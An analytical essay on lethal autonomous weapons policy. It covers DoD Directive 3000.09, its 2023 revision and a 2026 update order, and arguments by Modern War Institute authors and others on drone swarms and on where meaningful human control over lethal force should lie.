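# The Modern War Institute at West Point on lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

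## The institute, the weapons and the Pentagon's policy

The Modern War Institute is a research center at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains officers for the US Army. It studies recent and current wars and publishes commentary, research, podcasts and a journal. One of its subjects is lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick out and attack targets without a person authorizing each attack. The institute takes no position on them. Under its disclaimer, articles are the unofficial opinions of their authors, and the editors do not screen them to fit an editorial agenda. An argument on its website is therefore not the view of West Point, the Army or the Defense Department, even when the author is a serving officer. The legal series *Articles of War* comes from a separate West Point body, the Lieber Institute.

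The institute's main articles on the subject span a decade, beginning with Neania Buehler's in 2016. Lena Trabucco, who studies law and military technology, followed in 2023. Trabucco and another contributor, Burak Oktenli, look for human control mainly in what people do before a weapon goes into action. Ramos (2026), who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that the decision to kill in close ground combat should stay with a soldier. That article, the latest of the main ones, is dated 2 October 2026. How far these authors disagree with each other and with the Pentagon depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on what American policy already allows.

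### Autonomous weapons and the three "loops"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the second version of which was issued in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area for up to nine hours, searches for radar signals and attacks their source. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, stresses that a person sets the search area and radio frequencies beforehand, which keeps Harpy's behavior predictable. However, no person chooses the particular radar that it destroys.

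A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a "fire and forget" missile, for example, the gunner chooses a tank and launches, and the missile steers itself to that tank. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, rank the selected ones or time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. A drone sent after one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if it were sent to find any tank of a particular model.

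Public debate more often uses three "loop" terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the crew of a remotely piloted Reaper drone does before it fires a missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship, can work in this mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack, and Harpy is again the usual example. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories. The match is only approximate, because the Pentagon counts both Phalanx in its automatic mode and Harpy as autonomous. It has a subcategory, the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, for systems that a person can override.

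This technology is decades old. The Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defense missile and the Navy's close-in guns in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds the Navy's Aegis combat system and describes lethal autonomy as a half-century-old reality. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers all three systems. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch agree on the core of that definition, even though they want very different rules.

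Critics of the vocabulary think this breadth does harm. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials who worked on the policy, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without satellite navigation to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They see autonomy as a spectrum that depends on both the technology and the choices of the people who use it, so they think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They trace part of that year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to this confusion, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon of "autonomous weapon systems". Horowitz had already complained in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous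 Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that nobody knows what Amodei's phrase means. Diplomats have the same trouble. A United Nations expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but Horowitz and Kahn note that the report characterizes the weapons and does not yet define them.

The spectrum is a fair description of the machines, but it is less useful to an official who must decide whether a given weapon needs special approval. That yes-or-no decision requires a cutoff, and Directive 3000.09 exists largely to set one.

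### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers the Defense Department's design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Its basic rule is that the weapons it covers must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

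The directive requires enough testing, in realistic conditions and against an adaptive enemy, to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior and retest after a software change to check that safety features still work. Operators need training and an interface that they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive allows some risk, since its glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

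Most autonomous weapons must then pass two senior reviews. The first comes before formal development and requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They examine the plans to check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that the weapon's target selection takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. The second review comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings or data, and that the full legal review is complete.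 An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though not the testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects, not people;
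- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Phalanx gun guarding a crewed ship against missiles falls under the second item. An American copy of Harpy would fit none of the items because it hunts for targets without supervision, so it would have to go through the full review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

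This procedure does not forbid any type of weapon. Reviewers may approve or refuse even a machine designed to select human beings as targets. Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office when the current text came out, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An analysis in Lawfare calls the belief in a ban a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the department.

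The directive also does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in it, and its definitions would make little sense if the requirement were implied. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without a further decision by the operator, so if a person had to approve every attack, the reviewers would have no autonomous weapons to approve. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding whether to launch the weapon, where, for how long and against what. The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon's operating environment. The main rival standard is "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 proposed in 2013. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) considers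 "meaningful" also too vague and too contentious to negotiate over and would replace it with "mindful".

The directive specifies who must approve an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but not whether they have ever approved one. Tan also offers a "natural reading" of the directive, that the American military does not currently authorize any such weapon. This goes too far as a reading of the text, though it may be true in fact, and Tan knows of no report to the contrary.

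### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense issued the first version of its policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. A former member of the Pentagon office that later revised it wrote in War on the Rocks that it was the world's first such policy and that people misread it, with advocacy groups seeming to imagine a secret stock of killer robots and many officials thinking the weapons were forbidden. Before the reissue, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* saw no need for a broad rewrite but pointed out that one of the three reviewing posts no longer existed. The new version took effect on 25 January 2023.

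| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does not intervene once the weapon is active | "a human operator" | "an operator" |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised defense of crewed bases and platforms, never with people as targets | The same, against objects only, plus networked defense and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
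| Lost communications | A specific rule for armed uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Artificial intelligence | No AI principles | Five AI principles and tests specific to AI |
| Help for the reviewers | None | A standing working group |
| Waiver | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. The older definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the first directive came out, referred to a "human operator". The new one says only "operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The working group, with members from the policy, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff, advises the senior reviewers and can tell a military service whether its weapon needs review, but it does not approve weapons itself. The AI principles, which the Pentagon had already adopted in 2020, require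 AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable is the most concrete for a weapon, because it includes the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

In 2012 the Pentagon prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from starting to choose their own targets when their radio link failed. The current policy omits that rule. A drone built to choose its own targets after losing its link would now count as having an autonomous mode and would normally need the senior review, so reviewers would decide whether to allow what the 2012 rule prohibited. Jamming in Ukraine has meanwhile given armies a strong reason to want this ability.

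The reissued directive kept the human-judgment standard word for word, along with the double review. Jim Garamone described the core as unchanged in the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), and Horowitz called the reissue "not a major policy change". In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, called it the first major update since then. The two descriptions are compatible because the Pentagon substantially revised the procedure while leaving the principle almost unchanged.

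### Waivers, secrecy and the agencies outside

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against these weapons, objects to the waiver, to the secrecy around the process and to the fact that the directive does not bind other agencies.

The objection to the waiver has some force, because the text does not define "urgent military need" and such needs would arise daily in a war. But the waiver covers only the senior review. The rules on human judgment and testing would still apply, as would the military services' separate duty to have lawyers examine every such weapon. The removal of the 2012 exception, which kept legal review from being waived, therefore matters less, although senior officials would no longer have to see the lawyers' work under a waiver.

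The secrecy around these reviews is harder to defend. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or waivers. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The outlet observed that this could mean either that no program had met the conditions or that some program had received a waiver. Outsiders could not tell which. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in the AGORA database of AI laws and bills, would make notice of waivers a requirement of federal law.

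The directive also leaves a gap, because it applies only to the Defense Department's own components and would not cover an armed CIA drone. But a secretary of defense cannot give orders to the CIA, so the president or Congress would have to close that gap.

Defenders of the directive mainly discuss its purpose. The Lawfare analysis stresses that the directive adds a layer of scrutiny to the ordinary rules for buying and testing weapons, and the writer in War on the Rocks argues that armies need AI-enabled weapons because electronic warfare can cut the link to remotely piloted ones. These are good answers to someone who thinks it is a license to build killer robots. But they do not address the complaint about secrecy, because extra scrutiny reassures the public only if the public can learn that it took place.

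### The update ordered in 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a further revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the secretary of defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update, and it requires a review every year after that. The update must fit a policy of adopting AI faster, with fewer "unnecessary barriers", while keeping military AI reliable and controllable and commanders accountable. The memorandum contains no instruction on the human-judgment standard.

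It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Until a newer text is confirmed, the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

The order worried some in Congress. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary about the risks of a hasty update to American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn regard the Senate's draft, which has dozens of pages on military AI and autonomous weapons, as micromanagement that stems from misunderstanding. Staffing is also a problem, because the directive relies on AI principles that people must apply. *Pentagon AI oversight office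 struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports congressional auditors' finding that the Pentagon office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

Analysts also disagree about what a new text should define. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the important autonomy now lies in the software that links sensors, analysis and weapons into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn argue that software that recommends targets to a commander is not a weapon, because people still decide whether to pass those targets on to the operators of weapons. Their view fits the 2023 text, which excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Under that exclusion, however, if officers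 approve the software's recommendations without much checking, a machine may in effect choose the target while the weapon that strikes it still counts as semi-autonomous.

Tan would keep the existing categories and sharpen them, beginning with the "specific target group". The glossary already meets part of that request, because it clearly rules out general classes such as any armored vehicle. In Tan's own example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, the 2023 definitions do not settle whether it is still attacking the group that an officer selected or has begun to select targets for itself. The need for a senior review depends on the answer, as does how far the officer who approved the original target is responsible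 if the swarm hits the wrong vehicles.

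## The case for leaving the decision to kill with a soldier

Ramos bases his case on a mistake he made. In August 2009, three platoons went in at night on a high ridgeline in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan to hunt enemy fighters in a network of camps. By daylight they had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, Ramos's Rangers were pushing toward enemy positions while smoke from a burning ammunition cache drifted up the ridge. He could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices.

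Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking Ramos's patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos trusted his men and authorized them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one by gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. After a panicked radio call, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He writes, "I still got it wrong," even though he had air support, working radios and elite troops.

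Ramos argues that leaving the decision to a machine would be a mistake, though he expects many readers to conclude that a machine should have made it here. He thinks the temptation is growing as sensors outperform human eyes and ground robots move closer to the fighting.

### Why close combat is different

AI does well in structured, repeatable conditions with plenty of data, and Ramos describes ground combat as the opposite. A war-torn street is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles, civilians who move unpredictably and enemies who hide among them. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A figure in a second-story window may be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Soldiers handle such scenes by inferring intent from behavior, context and social cues.

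In Ramos's account, a computer instead compares arrays of pixels with statistical patterns learned from earlier data and produces a probability. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and other prominent figures in defense expect more data and computing power to close such gaps. Ramos replies that more data cannot solve some problems because there are limits on what a system can know, which philosophers call epistemic limits. He concludes that AI may inform a lethal decision in close combat but must not make it. His position is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve each attack.

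The claim about data is the easiest step to dispute, because a soldier cannot see intent either. He guesses at it from posture, clothing and what people on that street usually do, and he learned much of this from experience. Someone who expects machines to improve will say that the soldier is also matching patterns, only better ones. Ramos's argument is stronger when he stresses deception. An enemy who works out what the software treats as harmless can imitate it, which makes the old data misleading. But deception fools soldiers too, so it is a reason for caution about any shooter and does not by itself prove that a machine can never do the job.

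Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. His objection, then, is that machines lack a competence that certain places demand. If he objected to any machine taking a life, he could not make an exception for the ocean, where an autonomous missile that sinks a warship may kill far more people than a robot in an alley.

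Others draw the line by target. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the Red Cross committee's law and policy blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Drawing the line by target can lead to different results from drawing it by surroundings. A drone that hunts tanks by itself would fall outside this ban even in a crowded city, the kind of place that worries Ramos. A machine gun that picks out soldiers in an empty desert would be banned, although clutter would be a much weaker argument against it.

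### What the firefight supports

A trained officer with good information made the wrong decision, perhaps partly because the reports were less independent than they seemed, so the story does not show that human judgment is reliable. Once the intercepts had led the platoon to expect an approaching enemy, movement on the ridge was likely to look like one. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could do better, since they are less prone to confirmation bias, feel no fear and can combine more sources faster. He adds that a robot is expendable, so it can take the risk of holding its fire. These arguments apply well to the platoon, which was exhausted and under threat.

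They do not settle the matter, though. Lack of fear is useful only in a machine that can tell friend from enemy, and one firefight cannot establish an error rate for soldiers or machines. Software given the same intercepts and sightings might also have fired.

The story also doesn't match the theory. The child by the roadside is a problem about intent, but the error in Khowst looks much more like a data problem. As Ramos tells it, the error was about who was at a particular spot, and better tracking of friendly troops might have prevented it. Ramos largely grants this, writing that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. He would have welcomed the warning but still made the decision himself.

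This is a reasonable division of labor, and simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that an officer wrongly approves one in ten of the bad shots proposed to him, and that software fails to flag one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one bad shot in a hundred gets past both. With either check alone, one in ten would. These figures are invented, and the advantage shrinks if the same smoke misleads both or if the officer stops questioning the software. The officer's review also takes time. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for the people who are supposed to check it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

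The line between informing and deciding is also less clear than it sounds. Ramos relied on what his snipers and gunners told him, so his decision was largely to trust them. If software had supplied those reports, he would still have given the order, but the software would largely have chosen the target. He could at least question a sniper he knew. Ramos's rule means little unless the officer has some way to question what the machine reports and enough time to do so.

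The firefight better supports the idea that someone must answer for a killing. Ramos did so within moments, and nobody had to work out whose decision it was. Elke Schwarz writes in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026) that responsibility in warfare remains a human affair. A defender of autonomous weapons can agree and say that the commander who launches one is responsible for what it does. But Ramos could have refused this particular shot, whereas an officer who sends a machine into a district for an hour has approved an area and a type of target, and may know nothing about the person it kills. That makes it harder to blame the officer fairly for the death, unless the launch itself was careless.

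This argument does not depend on soldiers being better shots than machines, so it would still hold if AI improved. But if machines made fewer mistakes, keeping a person in charge so that someone could answer for the dead would mean accepting more deaths. Ramos avoids that choice by arguing that machines cannot replace human judgment in close combat at all. The firefight clearly shows that the task is hard even for people who are very good at it, but it isn't enough to establish that machines can't do it.

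### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drones and unconventional weapons, also doubts that machines can tell a fighter from a civilian, but proposes a different remedy. In a 2020 article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argued that governments should treat armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction, alongside nuclear, chemical and biological arms. In such a swarm, several drones on land, at sea, in the air or in space work together toward a shared objective, and they move and choose targets by themselves.

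An autonomous weapon that can move lacks one of the usual safeguards, which is being fixed in a place with few civilians. The South Korean SGR-A1 gun turret can choose targets, but it can't leave the demilitarized zone, where there are few civilians. The longer study behind the article, Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), describes a hypothetical similar turret on the Antarctic ice. It would threaten almost nobody if fixed in place, but with wheels it might move into a research station.

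Half of the case rests on scale. Unlike a bomb, a swarm can keep growing as long as its owner can buy more drones and the software can coordinate them, so a large enough swarm could exceed any death toll used to define mass destruction. Kallenborn cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. He says they could certainly cause mass casualties if they carried bombs.

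The Intel figures prove less than they seem to. Robert Tollast, in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), notes that drone light shows are entirely pre-programmed. By the definitions in Kallenborn's own study, that makes them "drones en masse", which follow a script or a human controller, rather than true swarms, whose members communicate and adapt. Tollast adds that one operator can now control 100 drones, but that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an autonomous attack near Bakhmut that involved ten drones and killed at least two soldiers.

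Kallenborn had little combat evidence in 2020 either, so the argument from scale is about what swarms could become. The closest case was a mass attack by about a dozen crude drones on Russian forces in Syria in 2018. The Russians claimed to have stopped them all, while a rebel group claimed to have destroyed an air-defense launcher worth $400 million, which Kallenborn could not confirm. He also accepts that air defenses, or even nets, could blunt such an attack.

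The other half concerns discrimination, the ability to attack fighters and spare civilians. As a swarm grows, people can no longer supervise each drone, so its owner has a strong reason to let the software choose targets. The software must tell a rifle from a rake in rain or shadow. Even then, a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a uniformed soldier may be too badly hurt to be a lawful target, unless he is still aiming a weapon. Kallenborn thought reliable discrimination might need near-human AI, which he considered unlikely soon, "if ever". Like Ramos, he expected the task to be easier at sea, where nothing hides a ship and warships look different from merchant vessels, but he called it a major challenge even there.

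The article calls swarms "inherently" unable to discriminate. The study more carefully says that they will be indiscriminate in the near term but that better technology may ease the problem, and it accepts Arkin's case as evidence for this. The study's claim is easier to defend, especially since AI has advanced a lot since 2020. But it makes the classification partly temporary, because new software could remove the moral objection even if the swarm kept the same drones and bombs.

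Kallenborn acknowledges in the study that poor discrimination is not unique to swarms. A single autonomous drone may confuse a rake with a rifle just as easily, but a swarm's size makes the consequences worse. To take another invented figure, if a drone chose the wrong target in one attack out of a hundred, a swarm of 10,000 drones that each attacked once would make about 100 wrong attacks. Those errors might also happen all at once, because drones running the same software are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. Kallenborn's argument needs both poor discrimination and scale, because scale alone would also apply to a very large stock of ordinary missiles.

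Even then, swarms are an imperfect match for older weapons of mass destruction. Those weapons kill by unusual means, such as disease, poison or radiation. The study concedes that swarms do not, and that they are less lethal. The term "weapon of mass destruction" has no settled meaning in any case, since one review found 20 definitions in use within the US government.

Kallenborn wants the label because the treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of space would then apply to these swarms, and governments could extend export controls to them. The label may also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll that the study cites, 17 percent of respondents favored American military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent did if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Kallenborn suggests that a 10,000-drone attack on civilians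 might justify intervention, while two drones sent against a military base in an existing war probably would not.

He softened the claim in 2024, when he wrote, again for the Modern War Institute, that certain swarms "may" be a new category of weapon of mass destruction. He took the spread of simple swarms for granted and suggested that the United States might even help its allies acquire them.

### Limiting a weapon or deciding who decides

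Kallenborn proposes to limit a class of weapon, and such a limit can apply long before any battle, when a state builds, sells or deploys the weapon. Ramos proposes a rule about who makes a decision, which applies when someone uses force, whatever the weapon's size. The same machine could therefore be acceptable under one proposal but not the other.

| Case | Ramos's rule | Kallenborn's class |
|---|---|---|
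| One armed robot choosing targets in a city street | Breaks it | Outside: not a swarm, and too small |
| 2,000 armed drones over a city, with a person approving every target | Satisfies it | Outside: people control the targeting |
| 2,000 armed drones over a city, choosing their own targets | Breaks it | Inside |
| The same self-targeting swarm against warships on the open ocean | May be acceptable | Inside, though discrimination is easier |

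In his study, Kallenborn states explicitly that in the second case, where the swarm is under human control, it is morally no different from any other long-range munition. This makes his class of weapons unusually hard to police. An inspector can test a shell for nerve agent, but the same 2,000 drones may enter or leave the class when someone changes a setting. Kallenborn admits that verification would be very difficult because full autonomy exists mainly in code, and he suggests technical controls such as operator authentication and firing authorizations kept off any network. In practice, these would put a person back into the decision, at least for the swarm as a whole.

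Advances in technology also affect the two proposals differently. In *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, warns that the pace of change is a major problem for any ban based on the technology of the day. Kallenborn's argument about discrimination is open to that objection, which he partly accepts in his study. Ramos's rule would not lapse as technology improves, but to defend it on grounds of competence, he has to be right about future machines as well as present ones.

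## The case for human control before the weapon is used

Ramos looks for human control at the moment of firing, but Lena Trabucco thinks people focus too much on that moment. Her September 2023 article for the Modern War Institute opens with an imagined strike by an AI-equipped Reaper drone. The drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to approve a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. The drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die.

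In Trabucco's scenario, the public then discusses whether the operator had meaningful human control, which she calls the wrong question. A campaign planner had allowed the drone to strike in remote areas, and developers had built software that could fire if the operator didn't answer. The request for approval made the Reaper look like a weapon with a human in the loop, but in practice the operator could only have stopped the strike.

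### Article 36's three elements

Article 36's 2013 report gave meaningful human control three elements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for proposing any particular object as a target.
- **Positive action:** a human operator must do something to start the attack.
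- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Trabucco objects to all three elements. She says the first adds nothing because the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to gather such information. But an existing duty can still be part of control. One item on the list, the reason a particular object came up as a target, also seems especially relevant to machines. The Reaper's operator had fifteen seconds to understand that reason and decide whether it was sound.

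Trabucco accepts that a positive action would count as meaningful human control and would keep the weapon from attacking independently. She objects that mandatory approval would bring back human thinking at a stage where it can be slow and prone to mistakes, when removing it is part of what makes autonomy useful. This is her least convincing objection, because her own scenario counts against it. The operator did nothing, so a rule that required an action would have stopped the drone from firing. The enemy vehicle would probably have got away, and over a whole war such escapes might lead to more deaths than the rule prevented. Trabucco doesn't attempt that comparison, though her objection depends on it.

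She considers accountability vital but separate from control, because it matters after an attack and has no effect on how the machine performs.

### Three stages in a weapon's life

Trabucco would look for control across the weapon's whole life cycle. Writers on AI often mention the "many hands problem", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is responsible when it fails. She also sees an opportunity in it, since each of those people has a chance to build in some human judgment. She picks out three stages.

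During design and development, engineers choose the type of AI, set the boundaries of its behavior and decide how it should respond to the unexpected. In the Reaper's case, someone had to decide what the software would do if the operator didn't answer by the deadline. If the engineers had made it hold fire, the six people would have lived, however slowly the operator responded. The same choice would have prevented similar strikes by every other drone with that software.

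The second stage is operational planning, which Trabucco thinks gets less attention than it deserves. Commanders and their staffs decide at this stage whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular place. Like Ramos, she considers the open sea much safer than a city, and she says the same of uninhabited deserts and forests. The decision also depends on the commander's style and on willingness to accept risk to friendly troops.

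The Reaper's planner had limited strikes to remote areas, and the drone apparently obeyed the limit, but people still died. If the vehicle was traveling at 50 kilometers an hour, or about 14 meters a second, it was only 14 meters from the residential area one second before reaching it. A missile fired from high altitude takes several seconds to arrive, so unless the software allowed for the flight time, the vehicle would have been among the houses when the missile hit. If the planner had barred unapproved strikes within a kilometer of housing, the drone would have needed approval to fire throughout the fifteen seconds. Trabucco doesn't say where the six people were. If they were inside the vehicle, the drone had misidentified its target, and a strike far from any house would have killed them too.

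At the last stage, tactical planning and engagement, operators supervise the weapon. Trabucco doubts that supervision alone amounts to meaningful human control. An operator who sees a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy may react differently from one who sees a 5 percent probability that it isn't, although the two figures mean the same thing. She asks whether the operator has control if the layout of a screen can change the outcome. Software can also act too fast for an operator to follow, especially one watching several machines, and operators can get bored during a long wait.

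The Reaper's operator could have refused in time, but hesitating over a vehicle approaching a residential area is arguably what a careful person should do. An earlier alert would have helped, as would a screen that clearly showed that the drone would fire unless somebody stopped it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, likewise argue that by the time an AI prompts its human overseer to approve or veto a strike, it is far too late.

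Control at several stages makes sense because the people at each stage have different strengths. Engineers can prevent thousands of bad strikes with one decision but know nothing about the particular street, while the operator knows more about the street but has only seconds. This doesn't establish how much control is enough. Trabucco says that meaningful human control doesn't reside in any single stage and that the three stages don't add up to it. She calls it "a moving target". Her account therefore gives no way to decide whether the Reaper was under meaningful human control, which is the question she expects the public to ask. Without a threshold, a government could point to careful engineering and a thorough plan and declare almost any weapon controlled. Her stages are more useful to an investigator who wants to know which decisions to examine.

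### Heather Roff and the individual attack

Heather Roff says that meaningful human control was never only about the operator. She began working on the concept in 2014 with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, who coined the phrase. A decade later, after a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, she complained in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that academics, politicians and campaigners had misunderstood it. She uses "control" to mean the processes and rules with which people govern the use of force, not physical control. No one has ever had full physical control over any weapon, since even a stone cannot be called back once it leaves the sling. Roff also thinks that insisting on a human finger on the trigger can be inhumane if it leads an army to fire an unguided mortar when a more accurate autonomous system would do less harm.

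The record supports Trabucco's account of the concept's history. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats by Roff and Moyes, divides control into what people do before, during and after the use of a weapon. The work beforehand includes design, development, acquisition and training. Trabucco's complaint about a narrow focus on the operator may be fair to much of the debate, but Roff and Moyes, two of the concept's main authors, had already looked well beyond the operator.

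The briefing also contains an answer to her objection about accountability. People who know they will face consequences behave differently beforehand. An engineer who might have to explain six deaths has a reason to design the system to treat no response as a refusal.

Roff and Moyes start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. They also assume that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't in control either. A hurried yes from the Reaper's operator might therefore have failed their test as well. They also look for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

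They are stricter than Trabucco about who must decide. In their view, a person must make a legal judgment about each attack at the tactical level, the lowest level of command in their scheme. Orders from the operational or strategic level can't replace that judgment, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. The Reaper fails this test if it had only the campaign planner's general permission to strike in remote areas. On this view, planning can add to human control over an attack but can't supply all of it, which sets a minimum that Trabucco's account lacks.

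However, the test depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes accept that a single attack may involve several uses of force against several targets, and that how large an area it may cover and how long it may last are partly open questions. If a tactical commander sent the Reaper after one convoy on one road, the strike might belong to an attack that a person had properly judged. It would be much harder to say this if the drone had been patrolling a province all day. Roff and Moyes want a requirement for human control partly to keep armies from defining "attack" more broadly, because a commander who approves force over a larger area and a longer time knows less about what the weapon will hit.

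In her later article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff says that meaningful human control is essentially the same as the Pentagon's standard of appropriate human judgment, because the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, like her own framework, places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people and not on weapons. But two governments can agree that people hold these duties and still disagree about whether someone must exercise them afresh for every attack. The 2016 briefing requires someone to do so and the Pentagon's directive does not, so the two standards differ more than she suggests.

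*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), an Army War College study, sets a threshold that is easier to meet. The framework has four pillars: certification of the people who plan for and use the weapons, authority to release them, restrictions on their use, and accountability when a mission goes wrong. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, Deveraux would count that planning as the required human judgment, so the Reaper strike might have met the threshold before the drone took off.

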